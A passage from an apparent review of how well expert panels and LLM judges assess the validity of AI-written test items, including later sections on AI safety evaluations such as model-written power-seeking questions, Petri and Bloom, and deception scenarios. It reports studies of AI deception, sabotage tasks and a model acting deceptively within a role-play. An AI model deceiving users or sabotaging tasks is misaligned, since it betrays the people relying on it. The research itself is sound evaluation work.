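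Disagreement among the experts limits what these comparisons can show. Their kappa was 0.75 for negative wording but 0.28 for absolute terms such as "always", and it was low or negative for several other flaws. They also agreed little on how well a question measured its intended learning outcome, with an intraclass correlation (1 when raters give identical scores) of 0.09. The correlation between the models and the expert consensus was 0.12 to 0.38. This comparison favours the models, because the consensus is steadier than any one expert. Even so, the models' weak agreement with the consensus is poor evidence that they judge content badly, because the experts had little common judgement to match.

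Moore and Diana describe SAQUET, a program that combines fixed rules with checks by an LLM. It was right on 94.1% of 5,149 decisions about 271 exam questions, but a program that always answered "no flaw" would have been right on 93.1%.

In a dental study, GPT-4 found 12 of the 44 flaws that two experts had identified. It caught all seven duplicate questions but only one of the 23 off-topic questions. Off-topic questions are the closest match in these audits to irrelevant items, so this result suggests that a model can spot repetition well and still approve content that does not belong. The result is weaker evidence about newer models, and the study included no sound questions, so it could not measure false alarms.

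*BenchMarker* (2026) applies the same kind of audit to multiple-choice questions used to test AI systems. It uses LLMs to check them against 19 rules from education, each with a definition and six examples. According to Moore and Diana, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.66 on questions from AI benchmarks and 0.39 on educational ones. Removing the flawed questions changed the ranking of the tested models more than removing questions at random did. This does not prove that the flaws distorted the ranking, since the remaining questions may differ in topic and difficulty.

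### Whether models side with experts or lay people

The idea that LLM judges resemble novices appeared earlier in research on response grading. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 25 requests in their field. Ten lay people per field did the same, and GPT-4 was the LLM judge.

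| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with an expert persona and lay people | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-4 with an expert persona and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

The written reasons help explain the gap. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one. Psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a patient, and they objected to answers that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such harms. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because companies had mostly trained their models on the preferences of lay people.

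The results are less certain than the reported p-value of below 0.0001 suggests. Every percentage for GPT-4 is a multiple of four, which suggests that each came from 25 verdicts. If so, the gap between lay people and experts is four requests in dietetics and five in mental health, and the expert persona changed one verdict in each comparison. Twenty-five verdicts per group could not produce such a small p-value, so the test presumably counted individual raters' votes, even though all the raters judged the same 25 pairs of answers.

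Preferring one answer to another is also a different task from finding faults in a question. In the survey audit, the models and the novices both flagged few problems, but often different ones, so the audit only weakly supports the view that LLMs share lay people's judgement.

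## Studies of items written by AI

When a language model rates AI-written items, the same model or a closely related one may have written them. High ratings could then reflect tendencies the two models share instead of the quality of the items. Human panels do not have this problem, and several have rated AI-written items.

### How human panels rate AI-written items

In *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT models write items that each describe a situation and offer four reactions, two typical of people high in a trait and two typical of people low in it. Panels of seven doctoral students in psychology used Lawshe's three categories to rate how necessary each situation was for measuring the trait. The paper's CVI is the mean CVR of all the items, not a share of raters.

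ChatGPT-5 wrote 200 items on five traits, and raters who did not know where the items came from gave them a CVI of 0.71, or about six "necessary" votes out of seven per item. GPT-4's items had a CVI of 0.76 in an earlier round, in which the raters knew that the pool mixed human and AI items. The 0.76 comes from only seven items about one trait and has a standard error of about 0.10, so the lower score for ChatGPT-5 does not show that the newer model writes worse items. The prompt made a much bigger difference. When GPT-4 received examples but no definition of the trait, its items had a CVI of 0.14.

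ChatGPT-5's CVI ranged from 0.84 for openness to ideas to 0.60 for compliance, but the differences between traits were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues required six out of seven votes to pass an item, and 75% of the items passed. The exact binomial test requires all seven votes. The published mean and standard deviation imply that about 40% to 60% of the items would have met that standard.

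The study cannot show whether GPT models write better items than people. Its 21 human-written items had a CVI of only 0.22, but they had been translated from German into Chinese, which lowered their ratings. For example, the raters unanimously rejected an item in which a guest refuses to give a birthday speech, because a blunt refusal is much less acceptable in China. Li and colleagues then kept only the ten human-written items that the same raters had rated well, which raised the CVI to 0.63 but biased the comparison in favour of the human writers. In another study, experts rated AI-written items mixed with originals from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test. They found many of the AI items good but rated them less suitable overall than the originals.

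A relevant item can still be unusable. *Expanding the Team* (2025) describes a 12-item test for social work interns that two psychometricians wrote with ChatGPT, at about five minutes per item. Five experts who had helped to develop or run the training programme answered four yes-or-no questions about each item. When asked whether the item matched its learning objective, they answered yes 93% of the time. All five said yes for ten items, four for another, and two for the last. Eleven of the twelve items would therefore have passed the usual I-CVI cut-off of 0.78. After discussion, however, the experts changed eight items and deleted one. The most common problem was that more than one answer could be correct, which a relevance rating does not cover.

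The same gap appears in a larger pool of items. *Generation of Kazakhstan's unified national testing variants using AI* reports that experts recommended 97.5% of 200 AI-written exam items, but they recommended 47% of the items only after corrections. Reporting only the first figure would understate how much work the experts still had to do.

An expert panel is still needed after automatic screening. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* used the program AI-GENIE to generate 60 items and cut them to 28, which scored perfectly on the program's index of whether items group as intended. Ten experts then rated the 28 items for relevance. The developers dropped eight items with an I-CVI of 0.70. The remaining 20 had an S-CVI/Ave of 0.90, but the experts unanimously rated only nine of them relevant, for an S-CVI/UA of 0.45. The developers then dropped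 every item with an I-CVI of 0.80, which left ten.

### A high index with an alpha near zero

Experts can approve nearly all the items in a pool without agreeing on which are weaker. Abouzeid, Wassef and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots' Role in Generating Single Best Answer Questions*, had seven medical school staff members rate 39 exam questions written by ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Bing. The questions' I-CVIs ranged from 0.71 to 1.00, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.016, about what random ratings would produce.

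The two results are compatible because the I-CVI measures the proportion of raters who approve an item, while alpha measures whether the raters distinguish between items in the same way. Suppose seven raters judge ten items and cast seven negative votes, so that the average I-CVI is 0.90. If all seven votes fall on one item, the raters agree perfectly and alpha is 1. If they fall on seven different items, every item passes but alpha is −0.10.

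The medical questions resemble the second case. The published I-CVIs imply about 24 negative votes out of 273, spread over 23 questions. Two assessors picked at random would differ on 17% of the questions, compared with 16% if the negative votes had been scattered at random, so alpha for these votes is about −0.08. The published value may also cover the assessors' scores for clarity and accuracy.

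Alpha can be near zero because the questions are all equally good or because the assessors cannot recognize the bad ones, so a low value does not show that the questions are bad. The ratings alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a few control items would help. Either way, nobody could use this panel to test whether an LLM judge finds the weak questions, because its members do not agree on which ones are weak. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* reports a similar problem with four experts, whose ratings of whether questions suited a medical exam had an intraclass correlation of 0.18.

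Experts agree much more when a pool contains many bad items. In *Transformer-Based Deep Neural Language Modeling for Construct-Specific Automatic Item Generation*, Hommel, Wollang and colleagues (2022) had two experts judge 283 personality items written by GPT-2, a much weaker model. Both experts endorsed only 53% of the items, and their kappa was 0.72.

Abouzeid and colleagues report scale-level figures of 0.83 to 0.91 and compare them with a standard of 0.80. They label these figures S-CVI/UA, the share of questions that every rater approves, but the figures are averages. The S-CVI/UA is 0.40 for three of the chatbots and 0.44 for Bing. Bing's average is lower than the others only because it includes a zero for a question that Bing failed to write. Without that zero it is 0.92, although Bing's questions scored lower for clarity and accuracy.

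### Judges that rate their own or related models' text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that LLM evaluators recognize and favour their own text. This preference is not necessarily a bias, because the judge may write better than the other models. Later researchers have tried to separate bias from real differences in quality.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by subtracting a reference judgement of each text's quality from the judge's score. If a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 and the reference judgement is 7.5, only the extra half point counts as self-preference. Some self-preference remained after this correction, including in models trained to reason at length. The result depends on how good the reference judgements are, just as content validation depends on how good the expert panel's judgements are.

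A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it to know the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often, on the same question, it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If the rates were 40% and 38%, self-preference would account for only two percentage points.

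*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested for self-preference without any generated prose for the judges to recognize. Ten models chose sets of story constraints from a shared pool and then rated one another's choices. When the judges were not told which model had made a choice, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controlling for quality and strictness. Judges raised their scores for choices labelled as their own and lowered them for choices labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. Developers can avoid this bias by not telling a judge who wrote an item.

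Even if the judge and the writer are different models, the judge may be biased if the two are related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a case in which one model generates training data, a second learns from it, and a third judges the second model's output. Preference leakage occurs when the judge inflates its scores because it is related to the model that generated the data. In test development, this could happen if a developer trained a small model on items by GPT-5 and had another GPT model rate the small model's items. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which compares judges by model family, cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

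None of these experiments used test items. A one-line questionnaire statement has little style for a judge to recognize, so self-preference based on style is probably weaker with such statements than with long scenarios for AI systems.

### Human-written and machine-written text in JUDGE-BENCH

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compares eleven models with human judges on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets released with the paper. Every model agreed more closely with the human judges on human-written text than on machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues take this as a sign that models are biased towards their own output.

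For ratings on a scale, GPT-4o's average correlation with humans was 0.68 on the two datasets of human conversation and 0.48 on the thirteen that were wholly or partly machine-written. Llama 3.1 70B's averages were 0.53 and 0.41.

These gaps are weak evidence of bias, because the two groups of datasets involve different tasks. In both datasets of human-written text, judges rated how plausible a reply was in a conversation. The others include translations, summaries, recipes and reasoning. GPT-4o's correlations within that group ranged from 0.17 for one set of translations to 0.82 for solutions to mathematics problems, so correlations vary more between tasks than they do, on average, between human and machine text. Correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are, which researchers would have to compare to detect favouritism.

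JUDGE-BENCH shows that results from human-written text may overstate a judge's performance on machine-written text. A developer who plans to have a model rate AI-written items should therefore test it on such items. The models in the study date from 2024, and current ones may do better on both kinds of text.

### When the writer and the judge share a mistake

A model that wrote the poem scenario because it mistakes flattery for deception will probably also approve the scenario when judging it. Hiding the source or rewording the scenario would not prevent this.

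Screening can miss most of the bad items if the judge misunderstands the construct in the same way as the model that wrote them. Suppose a model writes 100 items, of which 15 are bad because it misunderstands the construct and five are bad because of slips. A judge that catches 80% of both kinds would find 16 of the 20 bad items. A judge that shares the misunderstanding but catches 80% of the slips would find only four. A developer who saw it reject those four might conclude that the screening was working.

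Giving the judge a definition should help, but the judge may not follow it closely. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) varied how much information prompts gave about the criterion being judged. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.468 when the prompt only named the criterion and 0.469 when it added a definition and described each score. Averaged over all the models and criteria, detailed instructions improved the correlation by no more than 4%. The model may have relied on its own idea of the criterion, or the definition may have added nothing new. Relying on its own idea would be a much more serious problem when a developer defines a construct in an unusual way.

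Checking whether a model answers its own questions consistently also cannot establish that they are valid, as *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) points out. The paper had eleven models write common-sense questions with two possible answers, and people checked 300 questions from each model. A question counted as valid if two people independently chose the answer the model had marked as correct. The share of valid questions ranged from 10% for BLOOM-7B to about 46% for Llama 2 70B. These models are old, but the limitation of consistency checks applies to any model.

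### A crossed design

To separate item quality from a bias towards AI-written items, researchers need both people and models to write items, and both to rate every item without knowing its source. At least two unrelated models should take part, so that researchers can compare how a model rates its own items with how it rates another model's. Researchers also need an answer key that depends on neither group, for example from specialists with more time and information than the panel. The table gives invented results for 200 items from each source.

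| Written by | Good items, by the key | Passed by human panel | Passed by model A | Passed by model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 80% | 84% | 83% |
| Model A | 68% | 70% | 88% | 76% |
| Model B | 70% | 72% | 78% | 86% |

Both models are somewhat lenient with items from every source. Model A's pass rate is 6 points above the key's for human-written items and 20 points above it for its own, so it favors its own items by 14 points. It is only slightly more lenient with model B's items (8 points) than with human-written ones, so most of the bias is toward its own work rather than AI-written items in general. The human panel's pass rate is 2 points too high for every source, so the panel treats the writers alike.

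A simpler study in which model A rated only its own items would find that it passed 88% of them, compared with the panel's 70%. The study could not show whether model A is lenient with all items or only with its own. In an evaluation of AI-written critical-thinking items, four LLMs gave more generous and more uniform ratings than a human expert. That evaluation has the same problem because it included no human-written items.

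The design needs many items. If model A and the key disagree on a fifth to a quarter of the items, the 14-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points with 200 items per writer, and about 25 points with 25 items per writer.

Researchers could find out why model A gives extra approval to its own items by having someone else reword every item without changing its meaning. If the extra approval disappeared, model A was probably responding to its own style. If it remained, model A more likely relied on the same idea of the construct when writing and judging the items.

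Keeping human raters blind to an item's source is fairly easy. In the study of medical imaging questions, students and physicians identified the source correctly 49% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Can AI Write MCQs?* compared nursing questions by ChatGPT and by educators, and its assessors were right 51% of the time.

No published study appears to have run the full design on test items. In Ruiz Mendoza and colleagues' comparison of 84 entrance-exam items, people and ChatGPT both wrote and rated items, but with only one model the study could not distinguish self-preference from a general preference for AI-written items. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) used items written by people, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and had people and both models evaluate them. The models answered the items, with and without the text, rather than rating their relevance.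 GPT-4's answers agreed with people's answers more than people agreed with one another.

That study also found that readers could often guess the answers to GPT-4's items without the text. An item that can be answered this way does not measure reading comprehension. Human raters had missed this fault and gave GPT-4's items the top rating more often than those by Llama 2 or by human writers. They had apparently paid more attention to whether readers could answer an item with the text than to whether readers needed the text.

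### How AI-written items work with test takers

Test takers' answers can show whether an item is too easy, whether it separates strong from weak test takers, and whether items meant to measure the same thing produce related answers.

In *ChatGPT's quality*, Küchemann, Rau and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 write 100 physics questions. They discarded 70 for faults such as impossible situations or several correct answers, and two experts rated the remaining 30 on fifteen criteria. The researchers then gave 172 university students (173 in the paper's methods section) the 15 questions rated best within their topics and the 30 questions of the Force Concept Inventory, an established mechanics test.

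| | ChatGPT questions | Force Concept Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of students answering correctly | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Median discrimination index | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Cronbach's alpha, adjusted to 30 questions | 0.85 | 0.90 |

ChatGPT's questions had a slightly lower discrimination index and Cronbach's alpha. The discrimination index is the share of the top quarter of students who answer a question correctly minus the share of the bottom quarter who do. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a test's questions rank people and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. Students' scores on the two tests correlated at 0.79, close to the maximum that the tests' reliability allows (the correlation is 0.97 after correcting for unreliability).

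The experts were less successful at judging what each question measured. They had agreed that every selected question targeted a single concept, and the questions were meant to cover five. The students' answers did not fit a five-concept model well, but they did fit a three-concept model in which questions about motion and about combining forces merged with those about Newton's second law. The established test has had similar problems, so the weakness is not unique to AI-written questions.

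The study cannot show whether better-rated questions perform better, because the students saw only the best-rated ones. Nine of the fifteen had a perfect rating. For human-written personality items, Kreitchmann and colleagues' results suggest that experts' ratings predict performance to some extent.

Li and colleagues had 443 people answer 40 personality items, written by GPT-4 and left unedited, and an established questionnaire on the same five traits. The panel had rated items written by ChatGPT-5, not GPT-4, but both sets of items came from the same prompt, so the table allows a rough comparison by trait.

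| Trait | CVI of ChatGPT-5's items | Cronbach's alpha of GPT-4's items | Correlation with the questionnaire | Correlation corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to ideas | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Self-discipline | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Self-consciousness | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Gregariousness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Compliance | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

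The data provide no evidence that the CVI is related to how well the items performed, though five traits are too few to rule out a relationship. Across the traits, the CVI hardly correlates with the uncorrected correlations (r = 0.07). Compliance comes last in the first three columns of figures, which might suggest that the panel foresaw its problems, but gregariousness had the second-lowest CVI and the highest alpha. The questionnaire's own compliance scale was also unreliable, and after correction compliance does about as well as openness to ideas, the trait with the highest CVI.

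Unedited scales can work well when the construct is familiar. GPT-4 Turbo wrote scales of self-esteem and right-wing authoritarianism, which 140 American undergraduates answered along with established scales. The AI-written scales were at least as internally consistent as the established ones and correlated strongly with them, except for a modest correlation on conventionalism, one part of authoritarianism. The study also found no difference in average scores, but it compared standardized scores, which average zero by definition.

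No expert panel had rated these items beforehand, so the results can't show whether ratings predict performance. They do show that a scale can do well on such statistics without a panel's approval. The model's training data probably also included many similar scales. Two of its 25 items closely paraphrased items in the established scales, and another was almost a copy of an item in two other authoritarianism scales. The results are therefore weak evidence about scales for new constructs.

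*Looks good on paper* is the clearest evidence against relying on ratings, because lecturers missed a difference in quality that student tests revealed. When 109 university lecturers chose questions for a mock exam, 45% of their choices were AI-written, and they rated the AI-written and human-written questions about equally good. But when 336 first-year students took tests containing both kinds, the AI-written questions were psychometrically weaker overall.

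AI-written questions that an instructor has approved can still differ in difficulty from human-written ones. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor accepted ChatGPT's questions only after checking them twice, and found acceptable counterparts for 24 of 32 human-written questions. Students scored 74% on the AI-written questions and 83% on the human-written ones.

Other results are more favourable. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) used answers from about 500 students to compare AI-written questions with expert-written questions from a standardized American exam. The AI-written questions were somewhat easier but separated strong from weak students better. In *Rasch-based comparison of items created with and without generative AI*, Ruiz Mendoza and Pedroza Zúñiga analysed answers from 2,263 test takers and found that ChatGPT's questions were harder than the experts'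 but separated strong from weak test takers about equally well. Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate a test for a university course. Its questions separated strong from weak students well, and both experts and students rated them highly. High ratings and good performance can therefore occur together, but a study in which nearly all the questions do well cannot show that ratings predict performance.

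### Predicting how difficult items will be

Raters can try to predict how difficult a question will be before anyone takes the test. Four AI tools and two people who had taught English rated the difficulty of 20 reading questions from an English proficiency test, which 2,019 people had answered. The table shows how closely each rater's ranking matched the questions' real difficulty.

| Rater | Rank correlation with real difficulty |
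|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 |
| Human rater 2 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.41 |
| Human rater 1 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.19 |

The order of the raters is uncertain because there were only 20 questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.85 for Claude and from about −0.2 to 0.65 for the weaker human rater. Still, most raters had some idea of which questions would be hard. When the four AI tools estimated the share of test takers who would answer each question correctly, they were off by 16 to 20 percentage points on average, and all four tended to guess too high.

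These predictions are only indirectly relevant to content validity. A reading question may be hard because it requires a difficult inference or because its wording is confusing, and a rater who predicts its difficulty correctly may not know which. A model could also predict difficulty well and still approve a question that tests general knowledge instead of reading.

Models make a similar mistake when they simulate test takers. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared simulated answers with people's answers to a questionnaire on computer and mobile skills. On the computer items, people chose the lowest category 21.5% of the time and the models 0.18%. The simulated answers supported merging the two lowest categories and adding harder items, while the human answers supported keeping all the categories and adding easier items as well. No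 item fit badly by the usual limit in either set of answers, so a developer who checked only item fit would have missed the disagreement.

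## Evidence from AI safety evaluations

No published study appears to have calculated a CVR or an I-CVI from LLM ratings of AI safety items and compared it with an expert panel's. Safety researchers use models to write items, screen them and grade the answers, and some publish figures on how well their judges agree with people. Almost all of these figures concern response grading, such as whether a judge recognizes deception in a transcript, and don't measure whether the scenario was a fair test of deception.

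### Deception, obedience or role-play

A safety panel has to decide which behaviour a scenario would reveal. The bookkeeping scenario could have three versions. In each, the system's records show that it booked a payment twice, and someone asks whether the books are in order.

- Plain: the instructions tell the system only to keep the accounts, and a manager asks the question.
- Ordered: the instructions also tell the system to keep errors from the manager.
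- Crime story: the instructions cast the system as a crooked accountant in an interactive novel, and a reader playing the manager asks the question.

Suppose the developer defines deception as an uninstructed attempt by the system to make someone believe something it has reason to think is false. Ten experts vote on whether each version is essential, rate its relevance, and classify it as deception, obedience or role-play. The votes in the table are invented.

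| Index (cut-off) | Plain | Ordered | Crime story |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Essential" votes | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| CVR (0.80) | 0.80 | 0.20, fails | −0.60, fails |
| Relevance ratings of 3 or 4 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| I-CVI (0.78) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Sorted as deception / obedience / role-play | 9 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 7 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 8 |
| c_sv (0.51) | 0.80 | −0.40, fails | −0.70, fails |

All three versions pass the I-CVI because a "yes" is false in each, which most experts find at least somewhat relevant. The experts disagree most about the ordered version. The manager is misled whoever gave the order, so an expert who cares mainly about the harm could call it deception. However, the ordered version does not count in this test, which covers only deception "without being told to".

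Whether a scenario is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates scenarios for any behaviour a researcher specifies. One of its four published test suites instructs the tested model to carry out a hidden malicious task. According to its definition, the suite measures the model's ability to sabotage, not its motivation. Yet the results chart presents lower scores on all four suites as a lower propensity to misbehave. A panel that considered only whether the scenarios were relevant to sabotage would approve them as a measure of either ability or propensity.

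Role-play is harder to notice when the instructions never mention a role. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, prompted Claude 4 Opus to play an edgier version of itself, and it acted deceptively within the fiction. nostalgebraist argues that this is unsurprising because the model has read forums and papers describing what a misaligned AI would do. A scenario that resembles those texts might lead a model to act out the expected plot, even though a panel sees no role-play in the scenario. The example is weak evidence for this because the prompt pushed the model heavily towards the role. Developers could test the idea by varying the amount of dramatic detail in a scenario and checking whether the rate of deception changes.

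### Model-written questions about AI risk

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a dataset that is the best-known early attempt to have models write safety items. It contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as desire for power and willingness to cooperate with other AIs. People wrote about a third of the questions. Models wrote the rest, using one query to generate the text of each question and a separate query to identify which answer would show the behaviour. Crowd workers then spot-checked the results.

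*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a project from a 2024 training programme for safety researchers, re-examined the dataset. If the human-written and model-written questions in a category measure the same thing, a model should answer both kinds similarly. The average gap in answers between the two kinds was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of human-written questions and 88% of model-written ones.

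That extreme case may be a clerical error, because the project also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were reversed. If the 88% was calculated with a reversed key, the correct figure is 12%, and the gap shrinks from 63 points to 13. It is unclear whether the researchers corrected the keys before calculating the rates. Relevance ratings would not have exposed the error, because a question can be relevant to power-seeking even if its answer key is wrong.

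Other faults were visible in the text. Some answer choices contained hints about which one to pick, some records had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini score every question from 1 to 10, choosing a model from a different family than the question-writing models to avoid self-preference. Model-written questions averaged 8.1, human-written ones 7.2, and the examples that Anthropic's researchers had written to guide the models 7.5. This is item rating, but the researchers checked the scores only by reading a random sample and refining the prompt, and they published no agreement figure.

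The scores also cannot be used as an I-CVI, because the rubric combines relevance with correct labels, realism and sophistication. A flawless question that asks directly about the model's preferences gets a 7, while one that places the model in a situation can get 8 or more. Human writers may have scored lower partly because they asked more direct questions. The researchers later generated new questions and discarded those scoring below 7. This necessarily raised the average, from 8.1 to 8.5, so the increase is not evidence of better questions.

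The questions with inverted answer keys could have served as control items. The rubric assigns a 3 to a relevant question with the wrong answer marked, so a judge that read the uncorrected keys properly would have given most power-seeking and wealth-seeking questions a 3. An average near 8 in those two categories would have shown that the judge ignored the keys. The published averages combine all categories, so they don't show whether it did.

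In the project's "limit testing", the researchers told a model to give the most power-seeking answers possible and then the least, and looked for questions whose answers didn't change. This method does not depend on anyone's opinion of the wording. Many of the questions that failed were mislabelled or confusing. Questions about self-awareness often failed because models would not choose an option that described human experience, such as enjoying spicy food, even when told to. A relevance panel could easily approve such a question.

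### What automated evaluation builders publish

Newer tools generate whole conversations. Anthropic released one, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, and judge models score the transcript. The first version came with 111 seeds. Anthropic had people review the transcripts that the judges found most concerning. Bloom works similarly but tests one behaviour at a time and generates its own scenarios from a description of it.

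Both tools generate part of each item during the test. A panel could approve a seed about concealed accounting errors, and the auditor could then omit the records the tested model needs to notice the error. Experts would have to rate the finished scenarios as well as the seeds.

To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The rank correlation with their labels was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1's scores and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1's correlation is roughly 0.72 to 0.93. The team had refined the prompts using these two models' mistakes, which probably helped the two models do better than the other judges.

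Safety tests in medicine also compare LLM judges with clinicians. In *VERA-MH* (2026), an evaluation of how chatbots handle mental health conversations, chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among clinicians and at least 0.77 between clinicians and LLM judges. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on 50 responses. But the human raters accepted between 52% and 70% of the responses, so how lenient a judge appears depends on which human rater it is compared with.

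The table separates response grading from ratings of the test material. Only the last two rows are relevant to content validity, and neither has an agreement figure.

| Source | What the model judged | Published comparison with people | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Presence of the behaviour in 40 transcripts | Rank correlation of 0.86 for the best judge | Response grading |
| *VERA-MH* | Safety of simulated mental health conversations | Agreement of at least 0.77 | Response grading |
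| *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* | Whether 50 responses were appropriate | Judges more lenient than the stricter clinician | Response grading |
| *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* | Quality of about 24,500 questions | Spot checks only | Item rating |
| Gupta and colleagues | Invalidity and lack of realism of scenarios | None | Close to item rating |

The last row refers to extra scores that Bloom's judge can give. In a test of whether models favour themselves, Gupta and colleagues removed conversations that scored 7 or more for invalidity, lack of realism or the tested model's awareness of the test, and the measured rate of self-favouring rose slightly. However, the judge gives these scores after reading the whole conversation, so the tested model's behaviour could influence them, which could not happen if the judge saw only the scenario. If the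 judge tends to call a scenario invalid because the tested model behaved well, removing invalid scenarios will raise the measured rate of bad behaviour even if the scenarios were sound.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Bloom's scores distinguish models known to differ. They wrote system prompts that gave models ten unusual traits, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and compared them with the same models without the prompts. Bloom separated nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one told to do so. The models' answers provide useful evidence, but the altered models displayed the traits because a prompt told them to, and that prompt used the same description from which Bloom built its scenarios. The result shows that a trait can appear in the scenarios when a model is instructed to display it, but not whether the scenarios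 would reveal a trait that a model has without instructions and might hide.

Coverage also depends on which model writes the questions. When different models wrote political questions for Bloom, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned more towards the Democrats than any other model's. A set of questions could therefore be lopsided even if each one were relevant to political bias.

### Human panels on AI instruments

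Researchers have used the classical content validity indices to summarize human experts' judgments of instruments for evaluating AI. The instrument closest to a safety test comes from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated 960 conversations between chatbots and users in a suicidal crisis, and GPT-5.4 graded the transcripts. Six experts said whether they agreed with each of the 24 definitions in the grading rubric.

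The S-CVI/Ave was 0.90 for the definitions of user risk, 0.94 for risk recognition and 0.95 for chatbot behaviour. With six raters, these averages and the published minimums imply that 17 of the 24 definitions had unanimous support, five had one objector and two had two. Only the 17 unanimous definitions would have passed the exact binomial test. The two weakest, "early signs" of risk and "substituting professional care", had an I-CVI of 0.67, and Liao and colleagues revised the rubric in response to the experts' feedback. These indices cover the rubric's wording, not whether GPT-5.4 applied it correctly or whether the simulated users were a fair test.

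*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* measures how far users think a system shares their values, which is related to safety but is not a test of the system's behaviour. Seven experts rated the relevance of 274 statements from 1 to 4. The researchers kept the 106 statements with a mean rating above 2.5 and reported neither a CVR nor an I-CVI.

A mean above 2.5 is a lenient standard, equivalent to an Aiken's V just over 0.50, when the usual cut-off is 0.70. With seven experts, every statement that meets the I-CVI cut-off also has a mean above 2.5, but many statements with such a mean miss the I-CVI cut-off. For example, a statement with three ratings of 4, three of 2 and one of 1 is kept because its mean is 2.71, although its I-CVI is only 0.43. Even with this standard, the panel rejected 168 statements, far more than the panels in the direct comparisons of humans and models.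 After users answered the remaining 106, the researchers kept 13.

In *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026) used a much larger panel to help develop a framework for judging AI advice in intensive care. The 42 panelists voted on 24 criteria, such as the accuracy of the content. A criterion counted as necessary if at least 70% of the panel, or 30 people, voted for it. Twenty-one criteria passed, and the other three received 27, 28 and 29 votes.

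All three would have passed Lawshe's test, because the exact critical value for 42 raters is 27 votes (a CVR of 0.29). With a panel this large, the test establishes little more than a majority, so a stricter rule chosen in advance is reasonable. Yeh and colleagues also repeated the calculation without the votes of the eight-member steering committee, which had helped to write the criteria. The CVR verdicts stayed the same, but two of the 21 I-CVIs fell to 0.79, below the required 0.80. A developer who adds model votes to a panel could likewise publish the results recalculated without them.

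Intensive care is a profession with societies, training and shared standards, so it is possible to find 42 qualified voters. No comparable profession studies deception by AI systems, and the people who know most about it often work for the companies whose models the test will assess. The concepts are also less settled, which is a problem because a panel needs a written definition to compare items against. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* cites a review of 94 papers on AI value alignment, 79% of which neither defined nor described values.

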